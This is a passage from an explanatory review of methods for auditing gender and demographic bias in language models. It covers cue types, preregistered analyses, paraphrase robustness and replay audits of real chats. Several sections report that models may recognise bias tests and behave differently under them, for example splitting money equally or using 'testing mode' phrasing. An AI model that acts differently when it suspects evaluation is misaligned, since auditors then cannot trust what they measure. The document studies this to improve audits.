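The largest gender differences involved non-binary users. The models' answers to them differed significantly from those to men, women or both on six of the eight tasks. When the user's message included a gender label, the models agreed with the Reddit verdict 7.1 percentage points less often for non-binary users than for men, and told non-binary users 7.3 points more often that they could receive benefits. With real chat histories, both differences were in the same direction but smaller (1.7 and 2.3 points).

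The medical results depended more on the cue. When the message included a gender label, non-binary users got a recommendation to seek care 5.1 percentage points more often than men did. When the cue was a real chat history, they got one 0.8 points less often than men, a difference that was not significant.

For the name cue, Weeber and colleagues chose names that are equally common among male and female voters in North Carolina. They found no significant differences on any task. They call this condition "unisex" instead of "non-binary" because many men and women have such names and many non-binary people don't. The different results for the label and the names therefore don't conflict over how models treat non-binary people, because the label identifies someone as non-binary, while a unisex name leaves the person's gender open.

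### When the model plays the person

Labels also give different results from other signals when a model speaks as a member of a group instead of advising one. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five models write self-descriptions and social media profiles for 15 combinations of gender and ethnicity. They signalled the group with a plain label ("a Hispanic woman"), labeled fields ("gender 'female'") or a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"). They also varied the format by telling the model to be the person, asking it to think of such a person, or presenting the details as answers in an interview.

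The measure of stereotyping was the number of words that were significantly more common for a group than for a reference group, which was men for gender and White people for ethnicity. Titles with surnames produced fewer such words than plain labels in every model, and so did the interview format. Both also made the number of these words differ less between groups. Non-binary personas generally had the most distinctive words and the least varied descriptions. For White non-binary personas, the most frequent distinctive words included "gender", "binary", "identity" and "pronouns".

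The comparison between groups combines gender and ethnicity, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from replacing "woman" with "Ms." and how much from replacing "Hispanic" with "Garcia". The condition with titles also used ten surnames per group, while the condition with labels used the same words every time, and more varied prompts could lead to more varied texts. Lutz and colleagues checked this for the variety of the descriptions by analyzing each surname separately, and found similar results.

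A cue that reduces stereotypes can also hide real differences. In another task, where answers should differ between groups, Lutz and colleagues had the models answer opinion survey questions as a member of a group and measured how far the answers were from those of real people. The best-performing model, OLMo 2 7B, came slightly closer with labels in the interview format (a distance of 0.12) than with titles and surnames (0.14 in every format). Random answers scored 0.25.

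Explicit cues can have a much larger effect when the model has to associate a condition with a gender. For the ADHD subtype ADHD-C, *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) found that 93.1% of responses were associated with women under explicit gender cues, but only 60.7% under implicit ones. The share in the clinical comparison data was 61.3%. The study suggests that explicit cues may trigger behavior that developers trained into models to reduce bias, and that this behavior overcorrects toward women. This explanation differs from the idea that the model treats a label as a request for personalization, and the two may apply to different tasks.

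### What a chat history carries

Real conversations are the most natural of these cues, because a chatbot can often use earlier messages when a user asks for advice. But a conversation may contain little information about the user's gender. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K2.6 to infer users' characteristics from PRISM conversations. Its F1 score for gender was 58.6 out of 100, compared with 49.8 for always guessing the most common gender. The model guessed "male" too often, much as Llama guessed "White" too often in the study by Tonneau and colleagues.

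This is the closest available evidence on the strength of gender cues, and it suggests that chat histories are a weak cue for gender as well as race. However, it doesn't connect the model's guess to its advice, because Kimi gave no advice in this experiment. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested advice on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B instead. They also found only limited information about users' characteristics in the internal activity of Llama and Gemma.

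The gender gaps in advice were correspondingly small. In the PRISM conversations, the salaries that the three models recommended to men, women and non-binary people differed by only around $100, while individual conversations could change the recommended salary by as much as $20,000. The gender differences were statistically significant, but with thousands of conversations, even a gap too small to matter much in a salary negotiation can be.

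Neplenbroek and colleagues found that the topic of a conversation predicted the advice better than the user's characteristics did. Gemma's salary recommendations for two users from the same group differed by an average of $1,483 if they had discussed the same topic and $1,677 if they had discussed different ones. For two users from different groups, the averages were $1,508 and $1,681. Changing the topic therefore added between $173 and $194 to the difference, while changing the group added at most $25. These averages combine gender with age, ethnicity and other characteristics. Topic explains only a small part of the variation, since recommendations for two users from the same group who discussed the same topic still differed by almost $1,500 on average.

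Models can give women and men different advice because the two groups discuss different topics, even if the models don't infer anyone's gender. In PRISM, women were more likely than men to discuss pets and managing relationships. The models recommended medical care more often after conversations about pets and less often after conversations about relationships, so these two effects would partly offset each other. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to their statistical model, the estimated influence of users' characteristics fell by only about 15%, so topic is at most a partial explanation.

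They also told Llama and Qwen to make sure their advice was not biased toward or against any group. The average difference in recommended salary between the most distinct groups hardly changed, from $334 to $336. This would be expected if the models were reacting to the subject of the conversation rather than to a guess about the user, although models can also fail to follow such an instruction for other reasons.

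Topic is a confound when the auditor wants to test whether gender itself changes a model's answers. The auditor should then compare women and men who discussed the same things, as Tonneau and colleagues tried to do by matching opening messages in the Community Alignment Dataset. An auditor who wants to learn whether women actually receive different advice should leave the topics as they are, because a woman's earlier questions can change the salary the model recommends to her whether or not it detected her gender.

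## Audits with analyses fixed in advance

Weeber and colleagues found opposite gender gaps on the same benefits questions with two different cues, so an auditor who tried both could publish whichever result looked better. Auditors could choose among wordings, names and answer formats in the same way. Even an honest auditor might do this, because a prompt that produces a clear result can easily seem like the one that works.

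Chance adds to the problem. Suppose gender has no effect at all, and an auditor runs 36 independent tests with the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The probability of at least one false finding is:

*1 − 0.95³⁶ ≈ 0.84*

An auditor can guard against this by naming one main test before collecting any data and requiring stronger evidence from the others. A common way to set that stronger requirement is the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results declared significant. If only one of 36 p-values is small, it has to be below 0.05/36, or about 0.0014, to count as significant. The threshold is looser when several are small.

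### Charitable aid: the format changes the result

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) tried to explain why audits of the same models had reached opposite conclusions. One example is an audit by Nghiem and colleagues, in which two models preferred women's names when choosing among job candidates but proposed lower salaries for women when judging candidates one at a time. In the Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) describes a similar pattern. Models chose résumés with women's names more often when comparing two résumés, but rated men's and women's résumés almost equally when judging them individually.

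Lukk wrote requests for help with rent, medical bills or education and used 40 full names to signal race and gender. Fourteen models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several requests, or divided $10,000 among them. The requests in "transparent" prompts were identical except for the names, while those in "disguised" prompts also described different circumstances.

The results for race depended on the format. When models rated single requests, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White ones, and Hispanic and Asian claimants also scored slightly higher. In rankings, Asian claimants came 0.067 positions behind White ones, and Black claimants ranked neither higher nor lower. Gender had no detectable effect on the ratings.

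The gender gap in dollars averaged $25 in transparent prompts and $102 in disguised ones. If a woman and a man split $10,000, a gap of $102 means one gets $5,051 and the other $4,949. These averages ignore which gender received more, so they don't show whether the models favored women or men. Random variation also inflates them. If one model gives women $100 more by chance and another gives them $100 less, the average absolute gap is $100 instead of zero. Disguised prompts leave more room for such variation, so part of the increase may be noise. Lukk did, however, rotate the circumstances so that each applied to women and men equally often.

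The gap in transparent prompts is small because the median model split the money equally in every transparent prompt that compared a woman with a man, but in only 28% of the disguised ones. Lukk suggests that models may recognize a bias test or something that resembles one, but also considers a more charitable explanation, that equal shares are the right answer when two requests differ only in a name.

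### Hiring, lending and triage: 36 planned contrasts

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal would appear in decisions that regulators watch. They took 12 résumés, 12 credit files and 12 descriptions of emergency patients, and presented each one under all 40 names Lukk had used. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated each case from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked cases in groups of four. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties in the rankings, whereas Lukk had not. The experiment took 40,726 requests, about a fifth of them for follow-up tests added after the main analysis.

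The 36 planned contrasts covered every combination of three domains, three formats and four groups. Twenty-seven compared Black, Hispanic or Asian applicants with White applicants, and nine compared women with men. None was statistically significant after correction.

The correction made a difference in lending, where applicants with Black names received ratings 0.045 points higher than those with White names (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.074). That interval implies a p-value of about 0.002, so an auditor who had run only this test would have reported a significant advantage for applicants with Black names.

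The main test, fixed before data collection, was whether the difference between Black and White job applicants changed between rating and ranking. The estimated change was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17. The choice of group was odd, because Lukk had found a rating advantage for Black claimants but no ranking penalty. The interval is also wide enough to include a reversal of the size Lukk reported, as Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge.

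They therefore rely more on equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out an effect of a stated size. For hiring, the tests ruled out a rating difference between Black and White applicants larger than 0.084 points, slightly below Lukk's 0.09. After they added 600 groups of applications to the original 150, the tests also ruled out a ranking difference larger than 0.052 positions, which is below the 0.067 that Lukk found for Asian claimants. The rankings in lending and triage were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size.

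As another check, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings. Their analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. Its estimates for disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, which are about the size of the disputed effects, were roughly right but couldn't be distinguished from zero.

The evidence is weaker for gender than for race because the main test and the equivalence tests don't cover gender. The change in the gender gap between rating and ranking was 0.03 standard deviations in hiring, 0.01 in lending and −0.01 in triage, each with an interval of about ±0.17, so a format effect of 0.1 standard deviations could easily have gone unnoticed.

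Names were also the only cue, and Vohra and Ravikiran didn't check what each model inferred from them. Finding no bias with names alone doesn't rule out bias elsewhere. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) tested ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026 on two other tasks, attributing stereotyped phrases to a gender and judging moral dilemmas about sacrificing people. It found that gender bias was common and varied widely between models.

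When Vohra and Ravikiran ran Lukk's own requests through their five models, both effects they were checking had the same direction as in the original, but neither was distinguishable from zero. The reversal may therefore depend on something in the charitable-aid requests. It may also depend on forcing models to rank without ties, or on the choice of models.

### How uneven dealing of names creates a gap

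Vohra and Ravikiran also tested two rewordings of the rating instruction for hiring. Under the first, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than White applicants, but this gap was a composition error because the two groups had different applications.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A model rates four résumés 4, 3, 4 and 3, whatever name is on them. An auditor has a list that alternates between men's and women's names and deals them out in order, returning to the first résumé after the fourth:

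| Résumé | Rating | Names it receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1st, 5th, 9th: all men |
| 2 | 3 | 2nd, 6th, 10th: all women |
| 3 | 4 | 3rd, 7th, 11th: all men |
| 4 | 3 | 4th, 8th, 12th: all women |

Men average 4 and women 3, so the model appears to penalize women by a full point even though it ignores names. This happens because four is a multiple of two, so alternating men's and women's names gives each résumé the same gender every time. With five résumés, each would have received men's and women's names in turn.

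Now suppose the auditor rewords the instruction and every rating rises by 0.1. Women average 3.1 and men 4.1. Seen alone, this looks like a bias of −1 under the new wording. The effect of the rewording is a difference between two gaps, measured on the same résumés with the same names:

*effect of rewording = gap under new wording − gap under old wording*

Here it is −1 − (−1) = 0.

The schedule for Vohra and Ravikiran's rewording test had the same flaw, with 12 applications and 40 names. The last column below gives the difference in quality between the applications that carried Black and White names, judged by their ratings under the original instruction:

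| Instruction | Black names | White names | Gap | Quality difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.20 | 3.15 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| First rewording | 3.01 | 3.43 | −0.42 | −0.43 |
| Second rewording | 3.05 | 3.48 | −0.43 | −0.44 |
| First rewording, new deal | 3.23 | 3.17 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Second rewording, new deal | 3.27 | 3.24 | +0.03 | 0.00 |

The −0.32 came from a regression on the first rewording alone. When Vohra and Ravikiran instead compared the same applications under the old and new instructions, the effect was −0.01 for the first rewording and −0.02 for the second. They then reassigned the names so that every application had the same number of names from each group, and the gap disappeared from the raw averages too.

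The main experiment avoided the error because it paired every application with every name. Robustness checks are more prone to it because auditors often run them on a smaller sample to save money and can lose this balance. This check tested two paraphrases in one domain and measured differences by race, so it does not show whether rewording would change a gender gap.

### List position and questions about the test itself

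In the disguised rankings, list order had a larger estimated effect than the name. The applicant listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic difference was 0.049. The margin of error is too wide to establish that list order had the larger effect, and the list-order result is not among the 36 corrected contrasts.

Even a small position effect can look like gender bias. If an auditor compares women and men in pairs, lists the woman first in three-quarters of them, and being listed first gives an advantage of 0.11 positions, the order alone will give women an advantage over men of (0.75 − 0.25) × 0.11, or 0.055 positions. Listing each gender first equally often removes this advantage.

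Vohra and Ravikiran also examined whether models treat transparent prompts differently because they recognize a bias test. All five models gave tied ranks whenever four applications were identical except for names of different races. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, so the ties aren't specific to race. In a separate session, each model saw a request it had answered and said what the request was for, either by choosing from a list or in its own words. These are the shares that named a fairness or bias test:

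| Applications in the request | Chosen from a list | In its own words |
|---|---|---|
| Identical except for race of name | 100% | 89% |
| Identical except for hobby or neighborhood | 100% | 89% |
| Different quality, names of different races | 70% | 2% |
| Different quality, names from one group | 74% | 5% |

For disguised prompts, models' answers depended almost entirely on the question's wording. When "a test of fairness" was listed as an option, models chose it for most of these prompts, including those with no demographic contrast to detect. Identical applications and apparent recognition always occurred together, so the experiment can't show which of them causes the ties. The same uncertainty remains about the shift toward "they" that Gao and Kreiss called "testing mode".

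### Pain management with labels and names

A large audit published in November 2026, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, shows a risk of not fixing analyses in advance. Young and Matthews (2026) state that their analyses were exploratory and that they wrote their hypotheses after seeing the first study's results. While they were testing their code, one corrected p-value moved from 0.064 to 0.044 even though its data hadn't changed. The program estimated p-values from random samples, and adding another model had changed which samples it drew. They fixed the program, but an auditor hoping for a significant result could have stopped at 0.044.

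The first study gave four open models six invented cases of acute pain and asked for a pain rating from 0 to 10 and a type of painkiller. The line describing the patient either stated race and sex ("a 38-year-old Black woman") or gave only a name and age. The second study covered 17 models, some with several settings, and added 50 cases written by a clinician. Each comparison was between White men and another group on the same case.

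A pilot version of the cases included the patient's own rating, such as "Rates pain 9/10". Two models copied that number every time, and the other two did so in 83% and 61% of answers. An audit with this wording would have found no bias because the models were hardly assessing pain. Young and Matthews replaced the rating with a description of how the patient behaved.

The models' pain ratings showed no consistent difference between women and men, whether the prompt used labels or names. None of the 1,386 comparisons in the second study was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six were significant after a narrower correction within one model and setting, and all six favored Black patients over White men. Three of those six involved Black women, so the patients differed in both race and sex.

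The results for opioids are less conclusive. Young and Matthews cite an emergency-department study in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. Their first study couldn't exclude differences of about 20 percentage points, so it could have missed an 11-point gap like that one. On the 50 clinician-written cases, most differences were within 10 points, but more than half of the model configurations offered White men an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left almost no room for any other group to be offered one more often.

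The number of cases limits such an audit more than the number of answers. With six cases, the smallest p-value the case-level test could give was 0.031, too large to remain significant after correction for seven comparisons, however many answers the models gave. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which analyzed about 2 billion data points, similarly averages the results for each entity before testing.

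When names were the only cue, Gemma 3 rated every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's. Two names represented White men in those cases. The average difference was 0.133 points against Greg Baker and 0.010 against Todd Walsh, so nearly all of it came from the comparison with Baker. Young and Matthews didn't test this difference formally, and it may be due to chance.

In the clinician-written cases, the versions with names kept "he" and "she". Comparing them with the labeled versions tests the effect of removing the word for race, while sex remains explicit in both. Only the six invented cases test a name as the sole cue to sex. Both studies used a single wording of the instruction for each set of cases, so they can't show whether a paraphrase would change the results.

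### When rewording changes refusals

A model can also respond to a new wording by refusing more often. Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Locating*, studied geographic bias in decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. They asked for ratings of how intelligent the residents of 500 places were, and correlated the ratings with infant mortality, a proxy for poverty. A negative correlation means lower ratings for poorer places. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna:

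| Version | Correlation, coordinates | Refused | Correlation, place names | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.48 | 10% | −0.62 | 12% |
| Reworded introduction | −0.41 | 4% | −0.42 | 21% |
| Paraphrased topic | −0.58 | 0% | −0.60 | 8% |
| Scale from 1 to 5 | −0.21 | 17% | −0.31 | 17% |
| Reversed scale | −0.49 | 61% | −0.01 | 36% |

When the prompt gave coordinates, reversing the scale so that 0 meant the highest intelligence raised refusals from 10% to 61% and left the correlation almost unchanged. When it gave place names, the same change nearly eliminated the correlation. The 1-to-5 scale roughly halved both correlations while refusals rose by only 5 to 7 percentage points, which fits poorly with Wongso and colleagues' conclusion that rewording mainly affects this model's refusals. GPT-6 Luna rated almost every place close to 5, so small changes could easily reorder its ratings.

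Their overall bias score combines the correlation with the refusals:

*bias score = correlation × spread of ratings × (share answered)²*

With coordinates, the published figures imply a score of about −0.04 for the original version and −0.01 for the reversed scale. The score moves about three-quarters of the way to zero, even though the remaining answers correlate with poverty as strongly as before and are slightly more spread out. The new wording mostly reduced the number of answers, so an auditor who reported only this score would wrongly credit it with reducing bias.

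Refusals distort a gender audit more if they are more common for one gender, because the remaining answers then come from different questions for women and men. Young and Matthews checked for this imbalance. In their second study, only 70 of the 58,080 answers were invalid, and failure rates differed between groups by no more than chance would explain.

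## Audits built from real conversations

An auditor can test for gender bias by taking messages that people have sent to a chatbot, replaying each one under a woman's name and a man's name, and comparing the answers. Few people write to a chatbot the way auditors do, so prompts written by an auditor can be unrealistic even when the analysis is fixed in advance to stop the auditor from picking a convenient result. Real messages also vary in wording, so no single phrasing determines the result.

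### Replaying ChatGPT requests under other names

Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI built an audit from real conversations in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. They define first-person fairness as fairness toward the person using the chatbot, as opposed to an applicant or patient whom the chatbot assesses. They argue that people use ChatGPT more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

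ChatGPT can store a user's name and draw on it in later chats. When Eloundou and colleagues studied it, it had access to a name in about 15% of chats. They took about 1.1 million English prompts from paying users, changed the stored name and generated new answers. To test for gender bias, they used the 15 most common women's names and 15 most common men's names among Americans born from 1960 to 2023. They did not match the names for age. They replayed only the first message of each chat, because a different first answer might have led the user to reply differently.

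The researchers gave GPT-4o each request with a pair of answers, but not which name had produced which. GPT-4o judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so, which way round. The names had to be hidden because, when the instructions revealed them, GPT-4o called almost any difference harmful, and often did so again after the researchers swapped the names.

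Chatbot answers vary from run to run, so some pairs will look stereotyped by accident. The score subtracts these:

*score = share of pairs that match a harmful stereotype − share that match its reverse*

One real request was "suggest 5 simple projects for ece", where "ece" can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. For a user named Anthony, 95% of the answers were about engineering. For Ashley, the answers split almost evenly. If exactly half of Ashley's were about education, the stereotyped combination (education for Ashley, engineering for Anthony) would occur in 0.50 × 0.95, or 47.5%, of pairs. The reverse would occur in 0.50 × 0.05, or 2.5%, and the score would be the difference, 45%. If the answers split evenly for both names, each combination would occur in 25% of pairs and the score would be zero.

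Changing "5" to "some" made the answers the same for both names, so real messages are just as sensitive to small edits as invented ones. A replay audit deals with this by averaging over many messages, but its result for any one message means little.

### Rates by task and model

The audit covered six OpenAI models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. On randomly chosen chats, every model scored below 0.1%, or less than one net stereotyped pair in a thousand. The researchers also sorted requests into 66 tasks, which covered about a third of all prompts. Open-ended writing had the highest scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when users asked for a story, while the other five models stayed below 1% on every task.

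Further training had reduced the scores. Four finished models scored 3 to 12 times lower than versions of the same models from before reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards preferred answers. The comparison used 19 sets of requests, most of them chosen because they showed bias.

GPT-4o's judgments showed no significant difference in quality between GPT-4o mini's answers for women's and men's names. GPT-4o judged the answer for the woman's name to be simpler 52.1% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. However, its judgments of simplicity correlated only moderately with people's (0.48).

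GPT-4o's judgments of gender stereotypes agreed much better with people's. Eloundou and colleagues checked this using two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. Forty people rated each of about 50 pairs of answers, and their average ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.86. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the larger Llama 3.1 models did about as well, so the agreement didn't depend on an OpenAI model doing the grading. Eloundou and colleagues also took examples from the public data but give no separate bias rates for it, so it doesn't show whether the low scores on private chats would hold elsewhere.

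The scores also depended on whether ChatGPT received the name through Memory, which stores lines such as "User's name is Ashley", or through Custom Instructions, a profile that users write themselves. Across the 66 tasks, GPT-4o mini's scores under the two methods had a correlation of 0.94, but they were about twice as high with Memory. One plausible reason is that the text around a Custom Instructions profile describes the information as irrelevant to 99% of requests. The users' messages were real, but the gender cue came in a fixed template, which affected the scores as templates do elsewhere.

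All of these figures describe models from 2024 or earlier. OpenAI still uses the method, and included first-person fairness evaluations in the system cards (the reports that accompany new models) for GPT-5.5, in April 2026, and later GPT-5.6. The older rates can't be assumed to hold for either model.

### Do short tests predict longer tasks?

Auditors could skip the private chats if short artificial tests predicted how models behave in ordinary use. To check whether they do, Lum and colleagues compared how models ranked on a short test and on three longer tasks: bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for learners of English. In the short test, they gave a model "[occupation] is" and added up the probabilities of male and female words coming next. For the longer tasks, each model wrote 30 or 64 texts for each of 40 jobs.

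Seven models took both kinds of test. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 means that the short test and the longer task put the models in the same order:

| Longer task | Absolute difference | Gender skew | Stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Imaginary users | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. With only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so even 0.57 could be chance. The study also has too few models to rule out a moderate relationship.

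Results on the longer tasks didn't predict each other either. With two more models included, their average correlations were between 0.04 and 0.18, so a realistic test of bedtime stories can't replace a test of English exercises.

The short test gave some indication of which jobs a model would assign to men, even though it couldn't identify the least biased model. Lum and colleagues also wrote ten versions of every prompt and compared results across the 40 occupations within each Llama 2 model. When they averaged all ten versions on both sides of the comparison, the nine correlations for gender skew ranged from 0.33 to 0.66. This result needs checking, because the correlations mostly fell close to zero or below when they averaged only one side, which is hard to explain.

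Rewording also changed the short test's results more than those of the longer tasks. That is a reason to measure bias with longer tasks, but Lum and colleagues invented those prompts too, guided by media reports of how people use chatbots. They acknowledge that their prompts lack the variety of real ones and recommend that future audits draw on collections such as WildChat.

### The 2026 case for auditing the user's side

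In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) argue that most bias research leaves out the user. A model could pass every test of how it judges job applicants and still give vaguer career advice to women who ask for it. They propose "situated interaction auditing", which keeps a request constant and varies what the model can infer about the person making it. The cue can be a name, a writing style or an explicit statement such as "I go to church". Auditors should test these cues separately and together, choose cues that occur in real use, and decide in advance how to score the answers.

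Abeliuk and colleagues' treatment of confounds is the most contentious part of their work. A Chilean name can suggest gender, ethnicity and class at once, and they treat this mixture as part of what they are studying. A user called María Quispe brings all those associations to every chat, so an audit that removed them would describe a user who doesn't exist. This approach is reasonable for studying how the chatbot treats people with that name, but it doesn't justify calling the result a gender gap. The researchers accept that auditors interested in a single attribute also need other cues.

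Abeliuk and colleagues tried the method on requests for advice in Spanish, using Chilean names and three models. Overall, the effects were small and mostly not significant. The clearest ones concerned social class in career advice. GPT-4o mini wrote 0.48 standard deviations more positively to users with high-status names, whereas Qwen 2.5 wrote 0.37 standard deviations more positively to those with low-status names. The newer Qwen 3.6 showed no significant difference in tone. They did not correct for multiple comparisons across all topics, models and measures, so some of these effects may be due to chance. They also wrote the requests themselves and picked ones that seemed likely to reveal bias. The case study therefore illustrates how to vary the user, but it doesn't show how often real users encounter a difference.

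### Which wording should count?

Researchers who prioritize real wording can point out that test prompts resemble it very little. Eloundou and colleagues mixed 18,900 prompts from a published test of decisions, such as loan approvals, with the same number of real chats. Software that sorted them into two groups by similarity, without data on their origin, separated the two kinds with 99.7% accuracy. The test prompts came from only 70 scenarios, so they may have grouped together partly because they were variations on one another. A difference in content also doesn't prove a difference in bias. But generalizing from loan decisions to requests for stories requires evidence that the bias carries over, and Lum and colleagues' results suggest that it often won't.

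Artificial prompts are useful because they can identify a cause. Real messages that contain "5" differ from those that contain "some" in many other ways, so comparing the two groups would reveal almost nothing about the effect of the number. Eloundou and colleagues found that effect by changing only the number in one message. Abeliuk and colleagues likewise want every version of a request to match word for word, apart from the cue. They concede that real conversations are less uniform, and they ask auditors to say whether they favored uniformity or realism.

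There is also an argument for taking rare wordings seriously. A replay audit estimates an average:

*average gap in use = sum over wordings of [ share of requests with that wording × gap under that wording ]*

Suppose one request in 10,000 uses a wording that makes a stereotyped answer 50 percentage points more likely for women. That wording adds only 0.005 points to the average gap between women and men. But if a chatbot that knows its users' names receives 100 million requests a day, 10,000 of them will use that wording. If women send half of these, about 2,500 more women a day will get the stereotyped answer than if they had men's names. A random sample of 20,000 chats would contain about two such requests, far too few to reveal the problem.

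These positions conflict less than they seem to, because each suits a different claim. Estimating how often users encounter a gap requires real wording in realistic proportions. Showing that a particular word causes the gap requires a controlled edit, and a real message is a good text to edit. Finding rare failures requires a deliberate search, and odd or contrived prompts can help. But an auditor who finds a gap this way should also check how often people write similar prompts, to estimate how many users it affects.

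### What replayed chats leave out

OpenAI cannot publish its users' messages, so outsiders can't reproduce the rates or examine the requests behind them. However, Eloundou and colleagues published the text that ChatGPT receives with Custom Instructions, so others can run the same test on public messages. They say outsiders can't fully imitate Memory this way, and Memory gave the higher scores.

The main results also rest on a single type of cue, a stored first name. Eloundou and colleagues removed the few messages that stated or implied the user's gender. Those messages may matter more than their number suggests, since Weeber and colleagues found their largest gender gaps when users stated their gender outright. In a smaller test, Eloundou and colleagues compared the profile "I'm a woman. I live in Canada." with one that mentioned only Canada. Across 12 tasks, the scores correlated closely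 with those from the name test (0.98). It is unclear whether they were higher or lower overall, because the text describes them as lower but the chart implies the opposite. The two tests also used different grading instructions.

A larger omission follows from the method itself. The answers that women and men receive can differ for two reasons:

*difference in use = effect of the name on the same message + effect of sending different messages*

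Replaying a message under two names measures only the name's effect. If women and men ask about different subjects or write in different styles, they may get different answers even from a model that ignores names. Neplenbroek and colleagues found such an effect from the topics of earlier conversations. Measuring these differences requires conversations from users whose gender is known. LMSYS and WildChat don't include users' gender, and collecting it raises problems of consent and privacy. Abeliuk and colleagues suggest starting with PRISM and the Community Alignment Dataset, whose participants supplied details about themselves.

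## How to test whether a finding survives rewording

An auditor testing whether a gender gap survives rewording has to decide in advance which wordings count and how to tell a real change in the gap from random variation. The steps are the same for invented prompts and edited real messages.

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model that screens job applications recommends interviews for women more often than for men with identical applications.

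### Defining the claim and writing paraphrases

The auditor should first write down the claim and the wordings it covers. For example, "The model recommends more women than men when an employer asks in English whether to interview someone" covers every ordinary way of asking that question, but not requests for ratings, rankings or written assessments. Without such a limit, nobody can tell whether a contrary result from another prompt counts against the claim.

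Broader claims need testing across different tasks as well as paraphrases. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 200 stereotypes about gender and other characteristics. Five paraphrases of the same question left the models' ranking by bias mostly unchanged. But across four kinds of task based on the same stereotypes, 9 of the 28 pairs of models switched order at least once.

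The auditor should write the paraphrases before running any of them. They can use the definition of equivalence in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026), which requires the same intent, constraints and meaning, with no requirement added or removed. By this definition, "Should we interview this applicant?" is equivalent to "Should we offer this applicant an interview?" but not to "Is this applicant qualified?", because an employer may have more qualified applicants than interview slots. To prevent such changes in meaning, Gan and colleagues banned words like "true" and "acceptable" from their paraphrases, since these could turn a question about agreeing with a statement into one about whether it is accurate or proper.

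Software can do some of the checking. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had GPT-4.1 mini paraphrase factual and mathematical questions. They discarded paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, then had two models check the meaning of the rest. People who reviewed about 1,250 of the surviving pairs judged that 92% to 98% had the same meaning, depending on the dataset. That is good for a large benchmark, but a gender audit may have only six or ten paraphrases, and a single bad paraphrase could account for most of the variation between them. A list that short is easy for people to read in full. They should do so without knowing the results, and should also check whether any paraphrase has added or removed gender cues.

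The form of a paraphrase is a poor guide to whether it will change the result. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 50 prompts that ask models to grade answers, and coded features such as syntax, length and choice of verb. None of these features predicted better than chance how well the graders would agree. An auditor who tests only changes of verb therefore has no good reason to assume that changes of syntax are harmless.

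### Choosing and checking the cues

A second list of first names is a weak test of whether the cue matters. Tonneau and colleagues found that different lists shifted the answers in almost the same way, even though the lists had few names in common. A different type of cue, such as a pronoun in an ordinary sentence or an explicit label, is a harder test. The auditor should calculate the gap separately for each type of cue, because averaging the gaps would hide a disagreement between them.

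The women's and men's names should match on age, region, race and rarity, because each of these can produce a gap of its own. One way is to pair each woman's name with a man's name that was about as common in the same decade and region and among the same racial groups. The auditor needs many such pairs, and can then repeat the analysis with each pair left out in turn. When Vohra and Ravikiran ran this kind of check on their 40 names, no single name changed a main result by more than 0.02 standard deviations.

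The manipulation check belongs in a separate session, because asking a model whether the applicant is a man or a woman draws attention to gender and could affect a later decision in the same conversation. In a new session, the auditor can show the model the same application, ask for the applicant's gender and allow "can't tell" as an answer. The check matters most when the audit finds no gender gap. If a model favors women by 4 points when it recognizes their gender, but recognizes it in only half of the applications, the measured gap will be about 2 points.

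### Crossing, repeating and recording

Every wording should appear with every application and every name. Otherwise the women's applications under one wording may be better than the men's, which is how a false racial gap arose in Vohra and Ravikiran's rewording test. With 25 applications, ten names for each gender, six wordings and five runs of each prompt, a fully crossed audit needs 15,000 answers for each type of cue, or 1,250 per gender under each wording.

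The test should also rotate the order of any answer options. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), one small model favored the first option by 10.6 percentage points.

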